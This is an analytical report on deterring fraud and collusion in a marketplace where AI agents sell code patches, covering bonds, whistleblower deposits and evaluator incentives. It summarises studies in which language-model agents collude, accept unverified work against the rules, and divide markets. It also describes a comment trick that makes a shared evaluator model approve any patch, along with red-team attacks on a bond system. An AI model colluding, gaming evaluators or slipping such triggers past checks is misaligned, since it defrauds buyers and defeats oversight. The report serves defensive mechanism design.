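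Separate bonds prevent two customers from claiming the same dollar, but a surety that backs many sellers can still face large losses if those sellers fail together. If it covers $408 on each of 1,000 honest patches, it would normally expect about five false slashes, or $2,040 in claims. If a fault in a shared model affected 300 of those patches, claims could reach $122,400 at once. The surety may recover the money from the sellers, but it has to pay the marketplace first. The marketplace should therefore require it to hold enough capital to cover claims against the largest group of sellers that use the same model.

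## Deterring collusion between agents with different controllers

When colluders are separate businesses, accurate records list them as separate controllers, so grouping identities by controller does not link them. The marketplace could treat them as one controller if it had proof of their agreement, but they have a strong incentive to hide it.

A seller's bond still deters fakes if the seller bribes the evaluators, because the 30-day integration tests run after the evaluators vote. Bribery is more dangerous where the evaluators' decision is final, such as when no later test checks the work or when a panel decides whether to slash a bond. In those cases, the evaluators need bonds too.

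### The cost of buying votes

Sun and colleagues calculate how large those bonds must be. Suppose payment requires t approvals, and an evaluator who approves bad work loses a bond of b with probability q. A bribe has to cover that expected loss, so each false vote costs the briber at least qb. If the briber secretly owns the evaluator, it bears the loss itself. The seller needs at least t false votes, so a successful attack costs at least tqb on average. If success is worth g, bribery loses money when

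b > g/(tq).

Suppose three of five evaluators must approve a patch, and a later audit exposes a false approval 25% of the time. To deter collusion for a $100 gain, each evaluator must post a bond of more than $133. The five bonds would total about $667, compared with $400 for one evaluator deciding alone. Requiring four approvals would reduce each bond to $100 and the total to $500, but any two evaluators could then block an honest patch.

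A panel that hears appeals against slashing needs larger bonds, because a guilty seller has more to gain from corrupting its members. If two of the three members can return a $408 bond, and later reviews expose a corrupt vote 25% of the time, each member must have more than $816 at stake in the case.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- **Each vote has its own bond.** Otherwise an evaluator could sell many votes while risking a single bond.
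- **A false vote costs the evaluator its bond even when its side wins.** Some schemes penalise only the minority. A seller could then promise to cover the evaluators' losses if the bribe fails. If they all accept, they form the majority and lose nothing, so the promise costs the seller nothing.
- **False approval saves no effort.** If an evaluator saves $5 by not checking the patch, the minimum bond in the example rises from $133 to $153.
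- **Evaluators care only about their average income, and bribers keep their promises.** A cautious evaluator would demand more than its expected loss.
- **Honest evaluators reject the bad work.** If some approve it by mistake, the seller has fewer votes to buy.
- **The slashed money leaves the group of colluders.**

The probability q is also hard to estimate. If audits expose only 5% of false approvals, each evaluator needs a bond of $667. Sun and colleagues point out that subjective work may leave no evidence of misconduct, in which case no bond is large enough.

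### Reimbursing a partner who loses a bond

A seller can promise to reimburse any evaluator who loses a bond, but the calculation already counts that cost as part of the bribe. Reimbursing three evaluators with $134 bonds would cost the seller $100.50 on average, slightly more than the gain. Colluders could also share losses through a fund with many members. This would protect each member from a large loss, but it wouldn't reduce the average loss on each fake.

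The calculation fails if slashed money returns to the group. Suppose the marketplace pays half of each slashed bond to the buyer, who is secretly the seller's partner. The group then loses only half of each bond, so the minimum rises from $133 to $267. If the whole bond went to the buyer, no bond would be large enough to deter collusion. The marketplace could limit the buyer's share to a refund and put the rest into a fund for audits. Its staff shouldn't profit from that fund, or they would have a reason to invent faults.

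### When a trick costs less than a bribe

Larger bonds can't stop a seller who tricks the evaluators instead of bribing them. Suppose all five evaluators use the same language model, and the seller finds a comment that makes the model approve any patch containing it. If finding the comment costs $2,000 and it works on 50 patches, the seller spends $40 for each wrongful payment received. Tripling the evaluators' bonds from $134 to $402 would raise the cost of bribery from about $100 to $300, but the trick would still cost $40 per patch. The evaluators would lose their bonds for an honest mistake, so larger bonds would mainly discourage honest people from taking the role.

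Sun and colleagues compare C_dir, the cost of the cheapest bribe, with C_err, the cost of the cheapest way to cause a shared error. An attacker can choose the cheaper of the two, so raising the bonds can't guarantee protection against an attacker willing to spend more than C_err. The marketplace has to make shared errors more expensive to cause. A varied set of evaluators would help with this, and also with honest mistakes that evaluators share.

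The result doesn't cover attacks that combine both methods. If the trick works on one of the three evaluators whose votes the seller needs, the seller has to bribe only two, and the minimum total bribe falls from about $100 to $67.

### Paying colluders to report each other

Cartel investigators often rely on insiders. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes a truck cartel that the European Commission fined €2.93 billion in 2016. The manufacturer MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing the cartel. Leniency programmes typically offer full immunity only to the first company to confess, which gives each member a reason to report before the others do.

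*Breaking the Secret* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar scheme for robots that share tasks. Each agent posts an "honesty deposit", D, when it joins. If a member of a colluding group of n agents reports the group, it receives the other members' deposits, worth (n − 1)D. The reporter must also post a second deposit of D, which it loses if the report is false. The report carries a ring signature, which shows that one of the agents signed it but not which one. The reward is available only until the collusion causes damage, so an agent can't profit from colluding and then collect the reward.

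In the simulation, ten agents competed for tasks worth 100 units each. Two to five of them could collude by leaving tasks for one another or physically blocking the others. The models tested were Gemini 3.1 Pro, ChatGPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Without a deposit, the collusion rate was 100% for every model. At the least random setting, Gemini stopped colluding once the deposit reached 1,000 units, and DeepSeek stopped at 2,000. At the most random setting, it took a deposit of 3,000 to 4,000 units to bring all three models' collusion rates close to zero.

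The researchers then removed parts of the scheme:

| Part removed | Effect on collusion |
|---|---|
| Anonymity | DeepSeek's rate rose from 63% to 85% with a deposit of 1,000 |
| Reward for reporting | ChatGPT's rate rose from 53% to 67% with a deposit of 500; DeepSeek's rose again at high deposits, reaching 53% at 4,000 |
| Honesty deposit | Every model colluded 100% of the time |
| Reporting deposit alone | Not tested |

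Removing the honesty deposit also removed the reward for reporting, because that reward consists of other members' deposits. That test therefore doesn't show how much the threat of losing money achieved on its own. In a separate set of simulations, the whistleblower earned more than any other agent, but the researchers had decided in advance that one agent would report, so the simulations don't show whether an agent would choose to.

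The deposits in the experiment were also far smaller than the scheme's formal guarantee requires. In the worst case, two colluders take all 1,000 tasks, and the required deposit is half the total profit, or 50,000 units if the work costs nothing. Deposits of 1,000 to 4,000 probably worked because the colluders never came close to taking every task.

A report can be easier to check in the patch marketplace than in Liu and colleagues' scheme, where the manager watches whether the accused agents behave as described. A partner who knows that a patch is fake can identify the fault, and the marketplace can test for it. If such reports raised the detection probability from 25% to 40%, the seller's minimum bond would fall from $408 to about $253.

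### How colluders can exploit or prevent reports

Under Liu and colleagues' rules, an agent can profit from a false report. The size of the deposit doesn't change this because the reward grows in proportion to it, although they argue that a large enough deposit prevents false reports. A false report is profitable on average if the chance that the marketplace accepts it exceeds 1/n, where n counts the reporter and everyone accused. This threshold is 50% for an agent that accuses one other, but only 5% for an agent that accuses 19 others. Requiring a separate reporting deposit for each accused agent would keep the threshold at 50%.

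Idowu and colleagues warn that agents could also take turns colluding and reporting each other to collect rewards. If the marketplace pays the reward out of the slashed bond, colluders can only get their own money back. But that refund weakens the penalty, because a seller whose fake is about to fail could ask a partner to report it first. If the partner received half the bond, the minimum bond would rise from $408 to about $833, just below the $864 maximum that an honest seller will accept. The marketplace could avoid most of this problem by paying for reports made before acceptance and reducing the reward sharply once the tests begin.

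Colluders can also discourage reports by taking deposits from each other. Four sellers with $408 bonds could require each member to deposit more than $1,224, the reward for reporting the group. Liu and colleagues expect anonymous reporting to defeat this, because the group won't know whose deposit to keep. But the group could agree to destroy everyone's deposit after any report, without knowing who sent it. This would make reporting unprofitable, though it would also increase the group's losses if the marketplace discovered the collusion in another way.

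Anonymity is weakest when few agents collude. The ring signature hides the reporter among all ten agents, but usually only the colluders have the evidence. If only two agents colluded, the one that didn't report can usually infer that the other did. The reporter could then lose future business with its partner, so the reward has to cover that loss as well.

### Joint bonds and group liability

In a joint bond, several parties post money on the same job. Suppose a seller posts $408 and three evaluators who approve its patch each post $134. If they collude on a fake patch and the tests expose it 25% of the time, the group's expected loss is about $202, twice what it gains. The marketplace still can't reduce the seller's share, because a seller acting alone risks only its own $408.

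If evaluators lose their bonds whenever a patch they approved turns out to be faulty, honest evaluators will also lose bonds over faults they couldn't have seen. An evaluator whose approvals prove wrong 5% of the time would lose an average of $6.70 per patch. The marketplace would have to pay evaluators higher fees to cover this loss, or slash their bonds only when there is evidence that they skipped a required check or took a bribe.

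Group liability goes further by making sellers responsible for each other's separate jobs. Suppose five independent sellers each have one open patch, and an established fault in any patch costs all five sellers their $408 bonds. Each seller then has a strong reason to watch the others. But even if all five patches are honest, there is about a 2.5% chance that at least one leads to a false slash. Each seller would therefore lose an average of $10.10 per patch, slightly more than its whole surplus.

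A smaller shared penalty is affordable but gives members little reason to check each other's work. If each seller paid $20 whenever another member was slashed, false slashes of other members would cost it about 40 cents per patch. Even if one member faked every tenth patch, each of the others would lose only about 50 cents more for each patch that member sold, so it would not be worth spending $5 per patch to check them all.

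Group liability can also discourage members from reporting a fake, because the member who reports it would lose its own bond too, unless the marketplace exempts the first to report. Newcomers may struggle to find anyone willing to guarantee them, and cheats can form their own groups. Group liability is therefore best kept voluntary and limited to sellers who know each other and can already inspect each other's tests.

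### Written rules and enforced penalties

An operator could instruct agents not to collude, which would be much cheaper than locking up money. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested this in a simulated Cournot market, where companies choose how much to produce and prices fall as total output rises. Two companies sold the same two products and could collude by dividing the products between them. GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash ran the companies in same-model and mixed pairs.

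The researchers ran the market 90 times under each of three conditions. The first had no rules against collusion. The second added a written ban to each agent's prompt. In the third, a program searched public market data for signs that the companies had divided the market. It issued a warning first, then a fine, then a suspension, and companies could return to good standing by changing their behaviour.

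Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without rules and 5.6% with enforcement. The average level of collusion fell from 3.1 to 1.8 on a scale from 0 to 4. The written ban produced no reliable improvement. The paper explains that for enforcement to work, the expected penalty must at least match the extra profit from colluding, which is much the same condition as for bonds.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the fines. Agents under enforcement also received a notice every round with their status, the penalties they faced and advice on how to recover. These repeated notices may have influenced them even without a fine. Enforcement also reduced collusion without eliminating it, since an average of 1.8 is close to the level the researchers call "moderate".

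The main measures detect whether companies specialise in different products or dominate one of them. Two companies could collude without showing either sign by cutting their output of each product equally, which would raise prices but leave their market shares unchanged. An operator that copied this system would also need to monitor prices and total output.

### Collusion that outlasts its incentive

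*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) examines what happens when an operator intervenes after collusion has begun. Two agents repeatedly checked Python functions for bugs and then judged each other's work. The rules allowed an agent to accept its partner's work only after reading the complete log, but the logs were too long to fit in the agents' messages, so rejection was the only verdict that followed the rules. The agents earned 10 points whenever a verdict matched the true quality of the work, and accepting usually earned more points than rejecting. Cahyono counted a round as collusive when both agents accepted.

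The experiment used three models and 15 pairs of agents per model. Cahyono saved each pair's history at its second collusive round, then continued from that point under different conditions, for a total of 1,325 runs. The table shows the share of later rounds in which both agents accepted.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
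| Reward stops and agents are told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained 10-point penalty | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| 10-point penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| One agent replaced, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One agent replaced, reward continues | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| Both memories wiped, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Collusion was zero when one agent was replaced, but the agent that stayed still accepted unverified work in 73%, 99% and 56% of its verdicts for the three models, while the newcomer always refused. When the reward continued, the newcomer often learned to accept as well. Collusion resumed within five rounds in half of the GPT-6-Luna runs, compared with two out of 15 when both agents were new. It also resumed in 69 of 90 runs where the newcomer came from a different model.

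A well-sized bond might still work despite the penalty's weak effect, because the penalty only cancelled the 10 points for a correct acceptance. If 90% of the partner's work was correct, rejecting everything would have earned only two points more per verdict on average. A bond designed to deter cheating would make the difference much larger and easier to notice. The audit message also mattered, especially for GPT-6-Luna, so the marketplace should tell an agent why it lost money as well as how much.

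Removing the cause, by letting the agents send complete logs, worked better than either penalty. When Cahyono did this and planted faulty work, agents with a history of collusion accepted only two of the 135 faulty results. The marketplace should therefore make sure that honest evaluators can meet its rules before it penalises them, because larger bonds won't help if a required log doesn't fit in a message.

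Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *PROVE*, used a longer version of the same game to explain why agents drift into accepting unverified work. An agent that follows the rule and rejects learns that its verdict was wrong whenever its partner's work was correct, which was 87% of the time. Suppose a correct verdict earns one point and a wrong one loses one, with an extra penalty of λ for accepting faulty work. If c is the share of work that is correct, following the rule pays better only when

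λ > (4c − 2)/(1 − c).

The penalty must exceed about 11 points when 87% of the work is correct, and 196 points when 99% is. As in the verifier's dilemma, the incentive to check is weaker when sellers are reliable. The marketplace could counter this by penalising any approval that lacks the required evidence, even if the patch is correct.

Luo and colleagues used this principle to train an open model, Qwen3.6-27B, with rewards that depended on the evidence behind each verdict. Collusion fell from 65% to 1% of rounds, with no detectable loss of skill at the underlying tasks. A marketplace could train its own evaluators this way, but it can't retrain other companies' agents.

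None of these four studies put real money at risk. Liu and colleagues used simulated deposits, even in a demonstration with two physical robot arms and a robot car. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues deducted fines from simulated profits, and the other two studies used points. The agents also had no owners who could lose anything. In a real marketplace, a controller that has lost $408 can wipe the agent's memory, change its instructions or stop using it. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how language models respond to penalties than of how the companies controlling them would respond. The marketplace could partly reduce this difference by requiring a controller to reset the memories of colluding agents before they work together again.

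### Coordination that leaves no fault to slash

Sellers can harm buyers without delivering bad work. Suppose they all raise the price of a patch from $120 to $150 because their agents have learned that undercutting each other lowers the price every seller gets. Every patch passes its tests, so the marketplace has no reason to slash a bond.

Rewards for reporting don't help much either, because there may be no agreement to report. In Cahyono's experiment, 36 of the 45 pairs began to collude without an explicit agreement. Idowu and colleagues similarly argue that an agent that has learned to coordinate may have no internal representation of collusion that it could report.

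The marketplace could penalise suspicious prices directly, as Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues did with market division. A seller with 150 sales a month would gain an extra $4,500 from the higher price. If the marketplace detected the collusion in half of all months, the fine would have to be at least $9,000 to remove that gain. But prices can also rise together for innocent reasons, such as a higher fee for a model that most sellers use. If the marketplace wrongly fined independent sellers in 5% of months, each would lose an average of $450 a month, almost a third of its $1,500 surplus.

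Idowu and colleagues describe an experiment by Chica and colleagues with pricing programs that learn by trial and error. A large enough penalty on prices above the market average reduced collusion almost to zero. In the patch marketplace, the same rule would also punish sellers who charge more for better work, and it wouldn't penalize anyone if all sellers charged the same inflated price.

Changing how sellers compete avoids the need to prove a fault. Idowu and colleagues recommend sealed bids, where sellers can't see their rivals' offers. Rivals then can't immediately notice and retaliate when a seller undercuts them. Idowu and colleagues also suggest admitting new sellers regularly, publishing only delayed or average prices, and encouraging the use of different models.

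Another proposal, a rule by Banerjee that Idowu and colleagues describe, rewards the first seller to cut its price. If the other sellers punish it by cutting their own prices, the marketplace tops up its income. In theory, this promise is enough to make all the sellers compete, and the marketplace never has to pay. But the marketplace would have to distinguish punishment from ordinary competition, since honest rivals also lower their prices when someone undercuts them.

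## Testing the whole scheme before and after launch

Suppose a controller registers 20 identities in the patch marketplace and delivers five fake patches through each. Each fake brings in $110, and the tests lead to slashing for 25% of fakes. The table shows the controller's average earnings under four sets of rules.

| Rules | Fakes delivered | Average profit |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100 | $11,000 |
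| Five jobs per controller, no bond | 5 | $550 |
| One $450 bond per identity, shared by its five jobs | 100 | $4,140 |
| A $450 bond on every job | 100 | −$250 |

With a shared bond, each identity can lose $450 only once, however many of its patches fail. The chance that the tests catch at least one of five fakes is 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76%, so each identity loses $343 on average and keeps about $207 of its $550. If all the fakes use the same trick and the tests catch all or none, the controller keeps an average of $8,750 in total. Even perfect tests would leave the controller $100 per identity.

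With a bond on every job, the controller loses an average of $112.50 for every $110 it gains, a net loss of $2.50 a job. Capital costs would add about $3. The result is the same whether the controller uses one identity or a hundred, so full bonds make it less important to identify the controller. But the bonds cost an honest seller $5.21 a patch, more than half of its surplus.

Knowing which identities a seller controls lets the marketplace require smaller bonds, because it can ban all those identities after one fault. Suppose a seller has five open patches and a ban would cost it $300 in later profit. Without the ban, and ignoring false slashes, each patch needs a $400 bond to offset the extra $100 the seller would gain by faking it. With the ban, a bond of $217 per patch is enough if the tests catch each fake independently, and $340 if they catch all or none. If the seller can return under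 an identity that the marketplace fails to link to it, the ban costs it nothing and each patch needs a $400 bond again.

### When the checks or the links are worse than expected

The next table combines a limit of five open jobs per controller with a $450 bond on every job. It assumes the marketplace groups the linked identities together and treats each of the others as a separate controller.

| Identities linked | Fakes possible | Profit without bonds | Profit if p = 15% | Profit if p = 25% | Profit if p = 35% |
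|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 | 5 | $550 | $213 | −$13 | −$238 |
| 18 | 15 | $1,650 | $638 | −$38 | −$713 |
| 10 | 55 | $6,050 | $2,338 | −$138 | −$2,613 |
| None | 100 | $11,000 | $4,250 | −$250 | −$4,750 |

The first few missed links matter most. Missing two identities out of 20 triples the number of fakes the controller can have under test.

With a $450 bond, the attack becomes profitable once the detection probability falls below 24.4%, which leaves almost no room for error. At 18%, the low end of the range estimated from a trial with 100 known fakes, the controller would earn $29 a job, or $2,900 from all 100 jobs, but only $145 if the marketplace had linked every identity. Without those links, deterring the attack at 18% would take a bond of about $611 a patch. Good links limit the damage if the operator has overestimated how often the tests catch fakes, and full bonds limit it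 if the links fail.

These figures cover one round of sales. Without bonds or bans, a controller limited to five jobs could earn $550 every 30 days. Banning it after the first fault would limit its expected earnings over all rounds to about $720, because it has only a 24% chance of avoiding a ban in each round. The operator should test attackers that stay for many rounds as well as those that cheat once. Shang and colleagues calculated how often a protocol would have to check jobs if it used a uniform rate instead of their full mechanism. The required rate was 1.1 times their basic rate for providers with a δ of 0.95, but 2.5 times for more patient providers with a δ of 0.995.

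### AI agents attacking a bond system

AgentGate is software that makes an AI agent lock a bond before it takes a high-impact action. In March 2026, its builder had nine AI agents attack it. The only account of the results is the builder's own (Selfradiance, 2026, in *The Loop*).

The agents worked in three teams and made 97 attacks over five rounds. AgentGate caught 77 of them, including all 38 by the team that applied economic pressure. Selfradiance says the other 20 were known types, such as requests for system information that AgentGate makes public by design.

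The most useful finding came from good behaviour. One team completed 48 bonds without a fault, but AgentGate still let it lock no more than a brand-new identity could. A controller that ruined a good name could therefore carry on at the same scale under a new one. Selfradiance responded with three tiers:

| Tier | Bond limit | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| New | $1 | None |
| Established | $5 | Five successful actions, confirmed by at least two other identities |
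| Trusted | No tier limit | Twenty successful actions, confirmed by at least 20 other identities |

One malicious action sends an agent back to the lowest tier. Before release, an audit with an AI coding tool found that agents could climb the tiers through trivial actions, so Selfradiance made actions count toward promotion only if they put a minimum value at risk.

In three new runs, an agent with eight successes confirmed by two identities reached the second tier. Another with eight successes stayed in the lowest tier because only one identity had confirmed them. A third fell back to the lowest tier after a malicious action.

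Selfradiance treats the promotion as evidence that the rule works, but the two identities that confirmed the agent's successes were its teammates, and all three were under common direction. The rule originally required five confirming identities, and Selfradiance lowered this to two because a team of three could not supply more. Selfradiance acknowledges that coordinated identities could still cheat the system. A controller with 21 identities could get all of them into the top tier, because each would have 20 others to confirm its work. If AgentGate had counted confirmations by controller and ignored those from an agent's own controller, the promoted agent would have had none.

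The tests also missed part of the new rule, because the AI that planned the attacks never tried to exceed the $5 limit in three runs. Selfradiance then tested the limit directly, and AgentGate accepted $5.00 and refused $5.01. Nine agents were too few to reach the top tier. Nobody outside the project has verified the results.

### A ranking that fake agents try to climb

*Internet 3.0* (Krishanamachari and Rajesh, 2025) proposes AgentRank-UC, a ranking that combines how often agents hire one another with how well the work turns out. An agent with usage score x and quality score y gets a combined score proportional to xʷy¹⁻ʷ, where w is the weight given to usage. The combined scores of all agents add up to 100%.

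The simulation included a clique of five to ten mediocre agents that mostly hired each other. The table shows the clique's final share of the total score across three types of task.

| Ranking method | Clique's share |
|---|---|
| Usage only | 14–17% |
| AgentRank-UC | 11–12% |
| Quality only | 8–9% |
| Average success rate | 6–7% |

AgentRank-UC gave the clique a share about a quarter smaller than ranking by usage alone did. Ranking by quality alone reduced the share further, so the clique rose because of the usage data. If the market had 100 agents, as in the paper's other experiments, the clique made up 5–10% of the agents and still received a larger share than that.

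The paper also proves that a clique cannot take the whole ranking just by hiring itself more often, but the guarantee is loose. Suppose the clique has 10 of 100 agents and 10% of the quality score, and usage and quality have equal weight. If the usage score follows hiring links 85% of the time, a common setting in web ranking, the formula allows the clique up to 89% of the total score.

The proof also assumes that collusion leaves quality scores unchanged. In practice, the agent that hires another reports how the job went, so members of a clique could report that every job succeeded. The simulation drew each result from the hired agent's true skill, so the clique inflated its sales but never misreported its results. To counter false reports, Krishanamachari and Rajesh suggest auditing 1% to 5% of reporting relationships at random in each period, but they did not simulate false reports or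 audits. Their test also left out bonds, so it does not show whether the attack would be profitable.

### Attack cost against value at stake

*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) offers a better template for that question. It uses 90 days of x402 payments to rank new sellers for 813 buyers, who had spent $41,331 in total. The method starts with the sellers a buyer already pays, finds their other customers, and follows those customers' spending to new sellers. An attacker can create fake customers, but the fake customers gain influence only by spending real money with honest sellers that the buyer uses.

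The researchers calculated the cheapest way to raise a fake seller in these rankings. The table compares the most accurate version of Anduin with a common method that counts shared customers.

| Attacker's goal | Counting shared customers | Anduin |
|---|---|---|
| First place for all 813 buyers | $358 | $8,259 |
| A place in the top 25 for all 813 buyers | $50 | $554 |
| First place for the largest buyer, who spent $12,612 | $1.86 | $291 |

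Anduin made the attack on all buyers 23 times as expensive with almost no loss of accuracy. Its top-ranked seller was the one the buyer chose next 22.8% of the time, compared with 23.2% for counting shared customers.

The market-wide cost is 20% of the buyers' combined spending, but reaching the largest buyer costs only 2.3% of that buyer's spending, so an operator who looked only at the market-wide figure would miss the most attractive target. In the patch marketplace, three extra sales of fakes would cover $291. The operator should also check the cost of several positions in the ranking. In a simple ranking by number of customers, first place cost $217,539 because one seller was far ahead, but a place in the top 25 cost only $310.

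These costs may be overestimates for some attackers, because the payments to honest sellers buy real services that an attacker may be able to use. The proof behind Anduin holds only if no honest customer has ever paid the attacker's seller, so it does not cover a seller that works honestly for months before it cheats. Past spending, like past revenue, is only a rough guide to what an attacker could earn.

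### What simulated attackers cannot show

Simulated attacks are a good way to check whether a program follows its own rules. *AgentValve*, for example, stayed within its payment limit with up to 10,000 fake identities. But a simulation can test only the choices its designers give the attacker. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026), language models played saboteurs in a marketplace, with instructions refined over earlier runs. They controlled only their messages and votes, while the program handled production and trading and made them break every deal. The test therefore could not show whether a saboteur would do better by trading honestly for a while.

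Some results also largely repeat an assumption, as the rate of false penalties did in Zhao's tests of SYLVA. Others depend on which model is used as the attacker. If Liu and colleagues had tested only Gemini, they could have chosen a deposit too low to deter DeepSeek.

A test also needs a comparison with agents that have no reason to cheat. Cahyono tried and rejected two market games before settling on code review. New agents in those games had no competitive behaviour to return to, so Cahyono could not tell whether agents were still colluding or just repeating what they had done before.

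None of these tests can show what a nominee charges to lend an identity, whether a bribed evaluator keeps a promise, or how much a company fears legal action. To find out, the operator needs to run tests with people and real money. Reid and colleagues recommend having testers play the other side of a transaction. The patch marketplace could go further by hiring outside testers and letting them keep part of any money they extract, up to an agreed limit.

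### Before launch

1. **Measure the tests.** Submit at least 100 known fakes and 200 sound patches. If none of the sound patches leads to slashing, the false-slash rate is probably below 1.5%, just under the 1.6% at which a $450 bond uses up an honest seller's surplus. Set the bond from the low end of the range for p, not from the best estimate.
2. **Measure the links.** Ask separate testers to run several identities each, some through nominees, and record what each nominee charges. Even if the marketplace links all the identities of 20 testers out of 20, the true success rate could be as low as 86%. Include unrelated sellers who share an exchange or hosting company, to find false merges.
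3. **Try the limits directly.** Post one cent too little, open a sixth job on a bond meant for five, withdraw money on day 29 and pledge the same bond twice. Do not leave these attempts to an AI planner.
4. **Attack over several months.** Have testers build a good record before cheating, sell an agent with patches still under test, and return after a ban.
5. **Abuse the complaints process.** File false complaints from a buyer linked to a rival seller, and appeal against correct slashings as well as mistaken ones. Check that no slashed money reaches the person who caused the loss.
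6. **Start small.** Limit the whole marketplace to 200 open patches at first, so that even if all are fake, the sellers make at most $22,000 before the first results arrive. Reid and colleagues also recommend circuit breakers, which stop an agent automatically when it exceeds a set rate of actions or spending, though they note that choosing the limits is difficult.

The operator should delay the launch if a tester makes a profit after subtracting the cost of nominees and lost bonds. If the profit came from undetected fakes, the marketplace needs better tests or larger bonds. If it came from extra votes or newcomer credits, larger bonds on patches won't help, and the marketplace needs better links or smaller allowances.

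### Signals to watch after launch

| Signal | Warning sign | First change to consider |
|---|---|---|
| Slashes per controller | One controller has far more than the false-slash rate predicts | Pause its new sales and investigate all its identities |
| Disputes overturned | More overturned slashings per 1,000 patches | Stop slashing on the check responsible until it is repaired |
| Newcomers' exit rate | More sellers leave with clean records | Offer smaller first jobs, interest on bonds or a surety |
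| Ownership concentration | One controller's share of sales or votes keeps rising | Check its limits, and whether bond costs are driving out small sellers |
| Attack cost divided by value at stake | The ratio falls below 1 for any large buyer or type of job | Raise the bond or reduce the number of open jobs |

Each controller's slash count should be compared with the number expected by chance. If 0.5% of honest patches lead to a false slash, an honest controller with 200 patches would be slashed once on average. About four in every 1,000 such controllers would be slashed five or more times, so a count of five justifies an investigation but not a ban.

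A fall in slashings could mean that sellers have stopped cheating or that they have learned to pass the tests. The operator can tell the difference by planting 20 known fakes a month. If p is still 25%, the tests should catch about five, and would catch one or none only about 2% of the time. If they do catch one or none, the operator should improve the tests and require larger bonds until the better tests are ready.

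The share of slashings overturned on appeal can be misleading because it can rise when fewer patches are fake, even if the tests are no worse. If 10% of patches are fake, about 15% of slashings fall on honest sellers. If deterrence cuts fakes to 2%, that share rises to about half. The operator should therefore count overturned slashings per 1,000 patches. It should also review a random sample of unappealed slashings, because a high appeal deposit can discourage appeals and keep the number of overturned cases low.

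The operator should compare newcomers who leave after a slashing with those who leave after honest work. If more newcomers with clean records start leaving soon after the operator raises the bond, the bond is probably too expensive. If sellers leave while their identity checks or appeals are pending, faster decisions would help more than a smaller bond.

Changes in measured concentration can be misleading. If the largest controller's share drops while several new sellers start using related payout accounts, the controller may have split its business among nominees, and the marketplace should review the links between them. If concentration rises because a hosting platform has gained customers, the marketplace should identify those customers before it tightens the platform's limit.

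The ratio of attack cost to value at stake changes with prices. At $120 a patch, a cheat who spends $10 on a fake gains $110 and expects to lose $112.50, a ratio of 1.02. If the price rises to $125 and a fake still costs $10, the gain is $115 and the ratio falls to 0.98. Every extra dollar in price adds $4 to the bond needed to deter sellers who can only produce fakes.

The operator can apply the same idea to ratings by recalculating scores without suspect reviewers. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* found that suspect ratings on Base covered agents of every kind, while those on Ethereum were more targeted. If suspect ratings favour a few sellers, the marketplace should discount them and investigate those sellers. If they cover the whole market, a higher cost per rating or a limit on ratings per controller would be more effective.

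After changing a rule, the operator should measure new and existing agents separately, because existing agents may respond slowly to a change that works well on new ones, as in Cahyono's experiment. For patches, the first full set of test results isn't ready until 30 days after the change.
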